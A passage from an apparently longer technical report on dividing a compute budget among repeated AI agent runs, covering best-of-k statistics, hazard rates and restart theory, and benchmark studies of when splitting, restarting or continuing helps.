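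GPT-6 Astra's average score on 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer also varies little between runs. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran it five times on the whole set at a low reasoning setting, and it scored 90.8%, give or take 1.8 points. But results on individual tasks may vary more than the average does, so this figure doesn't show how much a second attempt at any one task would gain.

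The same model can be consistent on one task and erratic on another. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the best published models on scientific benchmarks, with 12 hours for each run. They ran it four times on each of six benchmarks. The results for three of them, as percentage improvements over the published model, were:

| Benchmark | Four runs | Mean | Expected best of two |
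|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval (genomics) | 5.8, 6.1, 6.2, 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 44.3, 45.1, 46.4, 47.6 | 45.9 | 46.8 |
| PFDelta (power grids) | 29.4, 32.5, 64.4, 65.3 | 47.9 | 59.5 |

The last column applies the pool formula to the four runs. A second run adds almost nothing on DART-Eval and nearly 12 points on PFDelta. Mars-Bench improves a lot in every run but gains less than a point from repetition, so the size of the improvement doesn't explain the difference. On Mars-Bench, the agent switched to a stronger standard network each time. On PFDelta, the best results depended on a non-obvious change to the training objective, which the agent found in only two of the four runs. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gains from routine engineering are stable and gains from insight vary more. Four runs per benchmark is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, repetition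 helps most on tasks that need a new idea.

### Where the normal model fails

The PFDelta scores come in two clusters, so they are nothing like a normal distribution. With their standard deviation of 19.6, the model predicts an expected best of four of 68.1, which is higher than any of the four runs. The error can be much larger than this. Here are the model's predictions for single Qwen agents on four of the tasks that Wang and colleagues used, next to the expected best from the recorded runs:

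| Task | Mean | Standard deviation | Best of 10: model | Best of 10: recorded | Best of 100: model | Best of 100: recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Node Classification | 52.1 | 11.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Ad Placement Optimization | 62.0 | 17.9 | 89.5 | 74.5 | 106.9 | 77.3 |
| KDA Chunk Forward | 7.27 | 3.27 | 12.3 | 11.2 | 15.5 | 11.8 |
| Carleson Formalization | 3.5 | 4.5 | 10.4 | 12.2 | 14.8 | 19.0 |

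The pools have only about 100 runs each, so the last column is close to the single best run and is itself uncertain.

The model does very well on Graph Node Classification. On Ad Placement Optimization, a contest problem about fitting rectangles onto a grid, it predicts a best-of-100 score of 106.9, although the maximum is 100. Failed runs cause this error by stretching the distribution downwards and raising the standard deviation, which leads the model to predict equally extreme runs at the top.

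When some runs fail, taking the best of several raises the expected score, but additional runs soon add little. Suppose a run crashes and scores zero one time in six, and otherwise scores 74. The mean score is 61.7. With two runs, the chance that both crash is 1 in 36, so the expected best score rises to 71.9. Further runs can add at most 2.1 points in total.

On KDA Chunk Forward, where agents write a fast program for a graphics processor, many scores fall just below a ceiling of 12, but the normal curve extends past it. The same happens with Model B from the first example of how a split can change a ranking, whose half-hour scores are uniform between 20 and 60. The best of its sixteen runs averages about 58, but the normal model predicts 60.4, which is above Model B's maximum score.

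Skew in the other direction makes the model too pessimistic. In Carleson Formalization, where agents fill in missing steps of a computer-checked proof, most runs prove very little and a few prove much more, so the best runs are further above the mean than a normal curve predicts. Pessimistic predictions are less common than optimistic ones in the data of Wang and colleagues. On 9 of the 12 tasks, the model's best-of-100 prediction was higher than the best score any agent reached.

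The best score from a large number of runs depends on the upper tail of the distribution, the part that contains the highest scores. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, therefore fit a normal curve to the tail alone and use it to predict the best score in a large sample from a much smaller one. In their data, the bulk of the scores was often skewed, but the tail closely followed a normal curve. Fitting a tail takes a fair number of runs, though, and FrontierSWE has only five of each model per task, of which at most one or two fall in the tail.

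## Time to first success and when restarting helps

On some tasks, only a working solution counts. A proof either passes the checker or fails, and a bug fix that passes the tests needs no further improvement. The best way to divide the time budget on such tasks depends on how long a run takes to succeed and whether its chance of succeeding grows or shrinks as it continues.

### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance of success in the next moment, given no success so far. If *F*(*t*) is the chance that a run has succeeded by time *t*, the hazard is

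$$h(t) = \frac{F'(t)}{1 - F(t)}.$$

Suppose 100 runs start, 40 succeed within two hours, and 6 of the remaining 60 succeed in the next six minutes. The hazard at two hours is then about 0.1 per six minutes, or 1 per hour.

Write *H*(*t*) for the total hazard that a run has passed through by time *t* (the integral of *h*). The chance that the run is still without a success is e^(−*H*(*t*)). One run with the whole budget *T* therefore fails with probability e^(−*H*(*T*)), while *k* runs of length *T*/*k* all fail with probability e^(−*kH*(*T*/*k*)). The short runs do better if

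$$\frac{H(T/k)}{T/k} > \frac{H(T)}{T},$$

which means that the average hazard over a short run is higher than the average over the full run.

If the hazard is constant, the two averages are equal and splitting makes no difference. If the hazard falls over time, the early part of a run is the most productive, and short runs repeat that part. This would happen if an agent's first idea either worked quickly or led nowhere. If the hazard rises, as when an agent has to build several parts before anything works, short runs repeat the least productive part.

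The Weibull distribution, a standard model of waiting times, covers all three cases with one number, the shape *β*. Measured against the full budget, its total hazard is *H*(*t*) = (*t*/*T*)^*β*. The hazard falls if *β* is below 1, stays constant at 1 and rises above 1. One full run succeeds with probability 1 − e⁻¹, about 63%, whatever the shape. For *k* runs the chance is

$$1 - e^{-k^{\,1-\beta}}.$$

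| Shape | One full run | Four quarter-length runs | Sixteen runs of a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (falling hazard) | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 1 (constant) | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 2 (rising) | 63% | 22% | 6% |

So two models can have the same success rate at full length even though one does better with many short runs and the other with one long run. That success rate alone isn't enough to tell which split suits which model.

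The same reasoning applies to a run already under way. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, write out the condition for AI agents. After time *t* without success and with time *r* left, a free restart is better exactly when

$$F(r) > \frac{F(t+r) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}.$$

The left side is a fresh run's chance of succeeding in the time left, and the right side is the current run's. Halfway through the budget, with a shape parameter of 0.5, restarting succeeds 51% of the time and continuing succeeds 25% of the time. With a shape parameter of 2, restarting succeeds 22% of the time and continuing succeeds 53% of the time.

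### A minimum set-up time

The trend in the first row of the table can't continue forever. With shape 0.5, splitting an eight-hour budget into a thousand 29-second runs would make at least one success almost certain, but no agent can read the task in 29 seconds. A more realistic model gives each run a set-up time *d* during which it can't succeed, and applies the Weibull distribution only to the time after that.

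In one example, the budget is eight hours, each run needs one hour of set-up, the shape is 0.5, and the hazard is scaled so that one 8-hour run still succeeds 63% of the time. Splitting the budget into two 4-hour runs raises the chance of at least one success to 73%, and four 2-hour runs raise it to 78%. With six 80-minute runs, it falls back to 73%. Eight 1-hour runs never succeed, because set-up takes up the whole of each run.

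For any shape below 1, the best length of a short run in this model is

$$\frac{d}{1 - \beta},$$

ignoring the need for a whole number of runs. This is twice the set-up time for shape 0.5, and five times for shape 0.8. The total budget doesn't appear in the formula. If the budget doubles, the extra time should go into more runs of the same length, at least on tasks where nothing counts after the first success. More generally, the best length is the one with the highest average hazard, so a run is worth continuing until its current hazard has dropped to its average since the start.

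### Falling hazards that come from the tasks

The hazard in these formulas is for one model on one task. Pooling many tasks can produce a falling hazard even if the hazard on each task is constant. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark have a hazard of 1 per hour and the other half 0.1 per hour. The average hazard among runs still without a success starts at 0.55 per hour. After three hours, nearly all of those runs are on hard tasks, and the average has dropped to about 0.16. Restarting is still neutral on every task, because the agent gets the same task again with the same hazard, so the falling average isn't evidence that a restart would help.

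To learn whether restarts help, researchers have to run the same agent on the same task many times. This takes much more time and compute for agents that work for hours than for ordinary search programs, where the theory of restarts comes from.

### The classical theory of restarts

Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman studied randomised algorithms in 1993. These are programs that make some of their choices at random, so they take a different time on each run. Their question was when to abandon a run and start again, so that the expected total time to an answer is as short as possible. If the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to restart after the same fixed time, again and again. (That time may be infinite, in which case the program should never restart.)

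Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed a universal schedule that requires no knowledge of the distribution of times to success. Its run lengths are powers of two, and each time two runs of one length are complete, a run of twice that length follows: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2 and so on. The expected total time is at most a logarithmic factor longer than with the best fixed cutoff.

In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) showed how much time restarts can save. They studied programs that solve puzzles by setting one variable at a time and backtracking when a choice leads to a contradiction. One puzzle was to complete a partly filled square so that every symbol appears once in each row and column. They made the program break ties at random and ran it 10,000 times on a single puzzle. Half the runs finished after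 at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks.

Such distributions have a heavy tail. The chance that a run needs more than *x* backtracks falls only as a power of *x*,

$$P(X > x) \approx C x^{-\alpha},$$

so the hazard is about *α*/*x* and keeps falling as the run gets longer. In the eight cases for which Gomes and colleagues report an estimate, *α* was between 0.10 and 0.67. Below 1, the mean of such a distribution is infinite. Their explanation, which they call intuitive, is that a few critical variables largely determine the rest. A program that sets those well at the start finishes almost at once. One that makes a bad early choice can search an enormous set of possibilities that contains no solution.

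On another square, with a total of 300 backtracks, the program failed about 70% of the time in one run and about 0.01% of the time when it restarted every four backtracks. The cutoff matters a great deal, though. These are the results for a problem of planning parcel deliveries:

| Backtracks before a restart | Runs that succeed | Mean total backtracks to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
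| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At the best cutoff, fewer than one run in a hundred succeeds. Cutting the runs to a quarter of that length makes the search take about 80 times as long. This is another example of the set-up effect, since a run must do some minimum amount of work before it can succeed.

With suitable restarts, the randomized program solved the delivery problem in a mean time of 95 seconds, while the original program, which had no randomness, took 108 minutes. A circuit-design problem that the original had not solved in 24 hours took 165 seconds with restarts. On a block-stacking problem, the time fell only from 30 minutes to 23, and Gomes and colleagues found no sign of a heavy tail.

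These results assume four conditions that hold for a puzzle solver but may not hold for an agent: the runs are independent, restarting has no overhead, the program recognises a solution as soon as it has one, and an unfinished run has no value. Gomes and colleagues point out that the universal schedule also assumes unlimited time, and they found that it often converged too slowly in practice. With an eight-hour agent budget and a 30-minute unit, the schedule allows ten runs, the longest of them two hours, so it never succeeds on a task that needs three hours.

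Jain and Vedam prove that no cutoff shorter than the budget is safe for every task. If every run would succeed just after the cutoff, restarting at the cutoff guarantees failure, even though a single uninterrupted run would have succeeded. But if some runs succeed exactly at the cutoff and the rest never do, restarting gives a better chance of success than waiting, provided the budget has room for at least two runs of that length. An hour without a working solution can occur on either kind of task, so elapsed time alone isn't enough to decide whether to restart.

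### Restarting coding agents

In the largest test on agents so far, restarting usually did worse than continuing. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, took 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents on reported software problems, each with a pass-or-fail result, and replayed different stopping rules under the same token limit. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, for example, a restart at 20,000 leaves 55,000 for the new run, and the agent has to explore the code again. Continuing solved more problems and used fewer tokens on average in 216 of the 224 combinations of token limit and restart threshold.

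A restart rule might still work if it could identify the runs that are going to fail. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several predictors, including a small language model trained for the purpose. Given a successful and a failed run on the same problem, the predictors' early scores ranked the successful one higher only about half the time, no better than chance. Runs on the same problem also mostly ended the same way (an intraclass correlation of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they always did). The predictors had some success at distinguishing runs on different problems, because some problems are visibly harder, but this doesn't help a restart rule because the new run faces the same problem.

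This evidence is about simple restarts from scratch, with one early decision and fairly tight token limits. Better-timed restarts can help some runs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the chance of success from continuing and from starting over at each step of a failed run. Restarting when starting over becomes clearly better would raise expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting every run at step 10 would lower it by 0.07. The gain to 0.57 assumes that the rule never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, but a harness can't identify those runs in advance. A live test still supports the comparison between restarting and continuing, since 240 fresh runs with the remaining budget succeeded 39% of the time, against an estimated 26% for continuing the failed runs.

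Small studies of restarting can mislead. Jain and Vedam ran agents on 19 problems from a mathematics library, with a limit of 30 model calls. Restarting after 16 calls appeared to gain 2.3 points for one model, but the whole gain came from a single failed run. The same restart lost 42 points for a second model.

### SEAR: one session or three

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) directly compares ways of splitting a time budget and measures how long models take to succeed. It tests five language models on simulated robot tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl. The agent writes a control program, tests it in simulation and revises it. A separate judge then runs the finished program from ten starting positions the agent has never seen, and the score is the share of those runs that succeed.

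Each model had either one full session or three fresh attempts with a third of the time each, of which the harness kept the best. A session lasted one hour, or two on RoboLab, the hardest of the five groups of tasks, so a short attempt lasted 20 or 40 minutes. To pick the best attempt, the harness used a validation score from ten other starting positions. The scores on RoboLab's 105 tasks were:

| Model | Median minutes to first success | One 2-hour session | Best of three 40-minute attempts | Change from splitting |
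|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 | 46.9 | 48.5 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36 | 18.3 | 21.1 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | 61.9 | 57.1 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59 | 23.1 | 14.8 | −8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 88 | 30.1 | 6.4 | −23.7 |

Among full sessions that succeeded at some point, two models had a median time to first success of 40 minutes or less. These two did slightly better with three attempts, while the three slower models lost 5 to 24 points. The two gains are about as large as the spread between repeated sessions, so it is safer to say that splitting didn't hurt these models than that it helped. The losses are much clearer. Opus 5 has the highest score in the table but did worse with splitting, and Gemini 3.6 Flash has the lowest single-session score but didn't, so model strength doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

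Splitting the time into short attempts hurt scores most on tasks with a hidden hardware fault, such as a badly calibrated arm. Opus 5 took a median of 28 minutes to reach its first success on these tasks, but each short attempt lasted only 20 minutes. It scored 96.7 with one long session and 30.6 with the best of three short attempts.

Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the better approach depends on how the time to first success compares with the length of a short attempt. In their data, splitting usually lowers scores substantially when most short attempts end before the first success. There is less support for splitting when success comes early. On robosuite, the easiest group, Kimi K3 first succeeded after a median of 13.7 minutes, within the 20 minutes of a short attempt, yet one session scored 76.7 on validation and three attempts scored 57.1. GPT-5.6 Sol was also fast on the hardware-fault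 tasks, at 11 minutes, but scored 5.2 points less after splitting. One likely reason is that the first successful program may work from only a few of the ten positions, and in a long run the agent can use the next half hour to make it work from the rest. Half of the runs also took longer than the median, so some may not have succeeded within the length of a short attempt.

Splitting may have hurt results on RoboLab partly because Kimi K3 was not told about its 40-minute limit and so did not pace itself for it. It submitted a program in only 10% of its 40-minute attempts, compared with 68% of its 2-hour sessions. On three of the other four groups, agents knew about their 20-minute limit, so they submitted earlier and more often. Announcing the limit on RoboLab would have made the test fairer and might have reduced Kimi's loss.

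Choosing by validation score can also overstate the gain from splitting. On RoboLab, the three-attempt winners of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.6 points lower on the final test than on validation. Opus 5 showed no drop, and the other models dropped by two points or less. Sol submits about twice as often as any other model, which gives it more chances to find a program that happens to suit the validation positions, and the harness then picks the attempt where this happened most. Splitting raised Sol's test score by 1.6 points, while the validation scores alone would have suggested a gain of several points.

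The best of three full sessions, which together use three times the budget of one, scored 17 points more than a single session on RoboLab and 5 more on robosuite. The RoboLab gain was 15 points when the best session was chosen by validation score. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore advise measuring a model's time to first success in a pilot, making each session at least that long, and using any extra budget to run more full-length sessions in parallel. This agrees with the set-up model, in which the best length depends on the task and a larger budget goes to more runs.

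### When progress accumulates

On most research tasks, the agent keeps improving its first working solution, sometimes for hours, and the improvements come at irregular intervals. A harness might restart the run at each dry spell, a stretch without improvement, on the assumption that the run is stuck.

Zheng and colleagues tested restarting after a dry spell, a period without improvement, by replaying recorded runs on AutoLab and FrontierSWE. Their baseline, restart-on-quit, starts a fresh run only when the agent ends one. Also restarting after a dry spell of 20% of the budget lowered the score by 4.6 points on AutoLab and 11.5 on FrontierSWE. At equal agent time, dry-spell restarts failed to beat simpler rules, such as single runs and splits, for any threshold between 5% and 30% of the budget. Even after 30% of the AutoLab budget had passed without improvement, continuing the old run scored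 6.2 points higher than giving the same time to a fresh one.

The loss hardly changed (10.0 points instead of 10.5) when Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with five recorded runs instead of three, where FrontierSWE had five. This makes it less likely that the loss came from the replay having few recorded runs, which frequent restarts use up sooner.

When runs of the same model are compared at the same point in a task, the odds of a new best score in the next step fall by 26% on FrontierSWE each time the wait since the last improvement doubles. On AutoLab they fall by about 8%, and that effect is less certain. A longer wait had no detectable effect on the size of the next improvement.

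The size of the next improvement depends on headroom, the distance between a run's best score so far and a reference level for the task. When a run was 10 points behind the others, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. Over the next tenth of the budget, it gained 2.4 and 3.0 points more, which are large differences given average gains of 6.6 and 3.8. For example, two GLM-5.2 runs on the same AutoLab task had both gone without improvement for about a tenth of the budget, so a dry-spell rule would treat them alike. The run with 65 points went on to gain another 22.7, while the run with 91 gained 1.0.

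### Stopping by headroom

The value of another step is the chance of an improvement times its expected size. If *π*(*x*) is the chance after a dry spell of length *x*, *μ*(*g*) the expected size with headroom *g*, and *c* the cost of a step in points, one more step is worth taking when

$$\pi(x)\,\mu(g) > c.$$

Suppose the time for one more step is worth 1 point. A stalled run far behind the reference might have a 5% chance of gaining 30 points, which is an expected gain of 1.5 points, so it should continue. A run that improved a moment ago but is close to the reference might have a 10% chance of gaining 4 points. It should stop because its expected gain is only 0.4 points.

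Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this in which the chance of improvement can also fall as the budget runs down. Continuing is always right when there is enough headroom, and stopping is right when there is little enough, however recent the last improvement was. A stretch without improvement can change the decision only when headroom is between those two levels. They estimate that it made no difference at 80% of steps on AutoLab and 72% on FrontierSWE.

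They turned this into a rule a harness can use. The reference level is the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the task. At regular intervals, the harness looks up how much other models' runs gained over the next tenth of the budget when they had similar headroom at a similar time. If the expected gain per unit of time is below a set threshold, the harness stops work on the task. If the agent quits before the harness stops work, the harness starts a fresh run.

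Using half of a task's time budget on average, this rule scored 5.9 points more on AutoLab and 5.4 more on FrontierSWE than the best alternative among single runs, splits and restart-on-quit. The gains were 6.3 and 5.5 points when Zheng and colleagues chose the settings on half the tasks and tested them on the other half, so tuning to the test data doesn't explain them. The same rule based on dry spells instead of headroom gained only 2.6 and 1.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which keeps working long after its productive phase, gained the most on AutoLab, 14.2 points.

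The half budget is an average across tasks. The rule moves time from runs that are nearly finished to runs that aren't, so it helps less when someone has eight hours for a single task. At an average of a full budget per task, the advantage shrinks to 2.1 and 1.3 points. The rule also needs results from other models on the same task. When the maximum possible score was used as the reference instead, the gain at half a budget was 2.4 points on AutoLab and a statistically uncertain 0.6 on FrontierSWE, where most scores are far below the maximum.

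### Why the classical theory still holds

On FrontierSWE, the hazard of a new best score falls the longer a run goes without one, and in the classical theory a falling hazard is what makes restarts useful. But restarting a stalled research run loses more than restarting a puzzle search. An unfinished puzzle search has produced nothing usable, so the program loses only its place in the search. A stalled research run already has working code and a score. The harness can keep the score, but a fresh run has to reach the same level again before it can improve on it.

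The classical condition still gives the right answer if "success" means beating the best score so far. Suppose a run reached 60 points after three hours, has been stuck for one hour, and has four hours left. If a fresh run also needs about three hours to reach 60, it has only one hour to beat that score, while the stalled run has all four. The stalled run's hazard may have fallen a lot and still be higher than the fresh run's, which is close to zero for the first three hours.

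Restart-on-quit easily passes the same test. Once an agent quits, its run can't improve any further, so a fresh run is worth starting if it has even a small chance of beating the old score and the time would otherwise go unused.

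## Repeated-sampling studies and the problem of choosing the winner

Researchers measured the value of repeated attempts on short problems before agents could work for hours. An attempt in those studies is usually one answer or one small program that is either right or wrong, which makes the mathematics simpler than for scores that keep improving. The studies found that much of the gain from repetition disappears when there is no way to tell the right attempts from the wrong ones.

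### Pass@k on one task and on many

Suppose a run solves a task with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If a run succeeds 10% of the time, four runs give a 34% chance of at least one success and sixteen give 81%.

In a split, *p* is the success rate of the short runs, which is normally lower than that of a full-length run. If one full-length run succeeds half the time, four quarter-length runs are more likely to produce at least one success when each succeeds more than 1 − 0.5^(1/4), or 16%, of the time. With ten runs of a tenth of the length, each must succeed more than 6.7% of the time.

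To estimate pass@k from *N* recorded runs of which *C* succeeded, researchers work out what share of all possible groups of *k* contains a success:

$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

This is the pool formula for the expected best, applied to scores of 0 and 1. With three successes in ten runs, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no success, so the estimated pass@2 is 53%.

The formula for a single task overestimates the share of tasks solved if *p* is an average over tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 50% per attempt and the other half 4%. Ten attempts solve nearly all of the easier tasks but only a third of the harder ones, which makes 67% overall. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 27% gives 96%.

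*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a real case with almost the same numbers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves a problem from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts solve only 61% of the problems, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Models tend to fail on the same problems, so mixing in attempts by a second model helps less than it would if their failures were independent. With Gemma-7B, another small model, mixing adds 1.6 points instead of 5.

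The average rises more slowly because (1 − *p*)ᵏ is a convex function of *p*, so its average over tasks is at least as large as its value at the average *p*. As with pooled hazard rates, the failures that remain are mostly on hard tasks. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Ten attempts then leave 9% of tasks unsolved, and a hundred leave 1%. On a single task with a 50% success rate, ten attempts reduce the chance of failure to 0.1%.

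*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds both patterns in recorded attempts. On each problem, the chance that all *k* attempts fail shrinks exponentially with *k*. The average of that chance over problems can follow a much slower power law, because many problems have success rates close to zero. Slowing improvement in the average is therefore weak evidence against making more attempts at any one task.

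### Early results on coverage and revision

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one answer solves. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02% with one answer to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of reported faults in real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

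These gains came from a growing budget, since 250 attempts cost 250 times as much as one. Brown and colleagues also compared costs, though between different models. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. More attempts did not help every weak model. The Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

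Earlier work comparing parallel answers with revisions is closer to the choice between several short runs and one long one. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers on MATH, because just asking a model to correct itself had mostly failed. They then compared *N* independent answers with a chain of *N* revisions, in which the model sees up to four of its previous attempts. The chain did slightly better overall.

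The best way to divide a budget of 128 answers per question depended on difficulty. Easier questions did best with a single chain of revisions, and harder ones with several shorter chains. Snell and colleagues' explanation is that a first answer to an easy question is often nearly right and needs only local corrections, whereas a hard question may need a different approach altogether. By choosing the division according to difficulty, they matched the best of 256 parallel answers with as few as 64 answers. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 answers per question and did not count that computation in the comparison.

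The result did not hold for all later models. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compares parallel answers with up to 40 rounds of self-revision for QwQ and R1-Distill-32b, two models that reason at length before they answer. For the same number of tokens, parallel answers raised coverage much more than self-revision did. One likely reason the studies differ is that the researchers only prompted these models to revise, while Snell and colleagues trained theirs to do so.

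### A fixed token budget for one, two, five or ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has made the broadest comparison of this kind on current benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The agent has tools and a lasting workspace in three of the five benchmarks, TerminalBench (command-line work), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and FrontierMath (research-level mathematics). The model answers questions without tools in the other two, HealthBench (medicine) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge).

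All models used the same simple harness, which summarised older history when the context grew too long and let the agent submit repeatedly within a run. In five runs per task, the agent learned after each submission whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In another five, the agent received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The harness ended a run if the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

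McFadyen and colleagues simulated short runs by truncating recorded runs instead of launching new ones. For a total budget of *B* tokens, they cut the recorded runs at *B*/*k* tokens and counted a task as solved if any of *k* runs had made a correct submission by then. They pooled the runs with and without feedback, which gave up to ten runs per model and task, and applied the usual pass@k estimator. For *k* = 10 there is only one possible group of runs, so each task counts as either solved or unsolved. They justify the pooling by noting that feedback can't affect the first submission, but this is not quite enough, because the first *correct* submission may come later, when feedback could have affected it.

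At the largest budget on each benchmark, ten runs beat one on average everywhere:

| Benchmark (tasks) | Largest budget, tokens | One run | Ten runs | Gain | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12) | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | +0.028 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100) | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | +0.028 | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench (86) | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | +0.063 | 5–10 million |
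| Humanity's Last Exam (100) | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | +0.189 | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench (100) | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | +0.283 | about 23,000 |

For agents, the last column matters more than the gains. On the three benchmarks with tools, one run is better over most of the tested range, and ten runs overtake it only when each run has roughly half a million to three million tokens. This is another example of the set-up effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs overtake one at about 22,000 tokens per run.

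Unused budget probably accounts for part of the gains. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on four of the benchmarks, and 66% on TerminalBench, ended because the agent kept repeating an answer. A single run that ends this way leaves tokens unspent, and ten runs can use more of them. As with restart-on-quit, the declared budgets are equal, but the amount of work done may differ.

The HealthBench gain is also less certain than it looks. A language model grades the answers, and McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved if the score passes 0.38 out of a maximum of 1. They checked the grader against two stronger models and found errors with a standard deviation of 0.24, about equally often too high and too low. They argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average, but pass@10 needs only one run above the threshold, and ten noisy grades are more likely than one to include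 a false pass. Grading error is a smaller problem on Humanity's Last Exam, where the same check found one wrong acceptance in 2,186 incorrect answers. Even a hundred independent submissions at that rate would add at most about 5 points, far less than the gain of 19.

### Newer models gain less from ten runs

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation between release date and gain, which compares every pair of models. The correlation was −0.73 on TerminalBench, −0.60 on FrontierMath, −0.47 on both HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro. Six models make 15 pairs, so −0.73 means the newer model gained less in 13 pairs and more in two.

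Some of the newest models did worse with ten runs than with one, even at the largest budget. This happened to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on FrontierMath, and to Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench.

Two changes could produce the general trend. One is that newer models more reliably solve the tasks they can solve at all, as McFadyen and colleagues show in a separate analysis, and a reliable model gains little from repetition. This would shrink the gain towards zero but could not make it negative. The other possible change is that newer models make better use of a long run. Ten short runs can do worse than one long run only if some long runs find their first correct answer after the first tenth of the budget, so the negative results are more direct evidence that these models made use of a long run.

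The evidence for the trend is thin, though. If release date made no difference, about 6% of random orderings of the six models would still show a correlation as strong as TerminalBench's, in either direction, and about 14% would show one as strong as FrontierMath's. The five benchmarks aren't independent tests, because they all use the same six models from two companies. FrontierMath has only 12 tasks here, and its average gain of 0.028 amounts to two more solutions among 72 combinations of model and task. One or two tasks could decide whether a model gains or loses. These problems come from the benchmark's public set, so newer models may also have seen some of them in training.

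### Keeping the best result

Pass@k counts a success if any of the runs produces a correct answer. A user has to submit one answer, so the chance of success is the chance that a correct answer exists times the chance of then picking it. Long runs have a similar problem, because the agent's last submission may be worse than an earlier one.

Snell and colleagues studied chains of revisions, in which about 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision. They therefore used a scorer or a majority vote to choose an answer from the whole chain. McFadyen and colleagues rescored their runs without feedback, counting only the first or only the last submission instead of the best. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they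 had it. The comparison between one run and ten came out the same whether the first, last or best submission was counted.

For research agents, keeping the best result matters more than restarting. In the replay by Zheng and colleagues, restart-on-quit gained about 4 points when it returned the best attempt's result but lost about 8 when it returned the last attempt's, a difference of about 12 points on both benchmarks.

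### A noisy validation score

When the real score is hidden, the agent or harness can choose the winner by testing each result on separate validation data. The validation score is the real score plus some error. If the errors differ between runs, picking the highest validation score favors runs with lucky errors as well as runs with high real scores.

Suppose real scores are normal with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation *ν*. Validation scores then have a standard deviation of √(*σ*² + *ν*²), and the winner's validation score is *aₖ* times that above the mean, where *aₖ* is the expected maximum of *k* standard normal variables. On average, only a share *σ*²/(*σ*² + *ν*²) of any lead on validation is real. The real score of the chosen run is therefore

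$$\mu + a_k \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \nu^2}}.$$

With four runs and a standard deviation of 10 points for both the real scores and the scoring errors, the winner scores 14.6 points above the average run but is really only 7.3 points better. With a perfect scorer, it would be 10.3 points better. With the imperfect scorer, a long run does better than the split if it averages more than 7.3 points above a short one.

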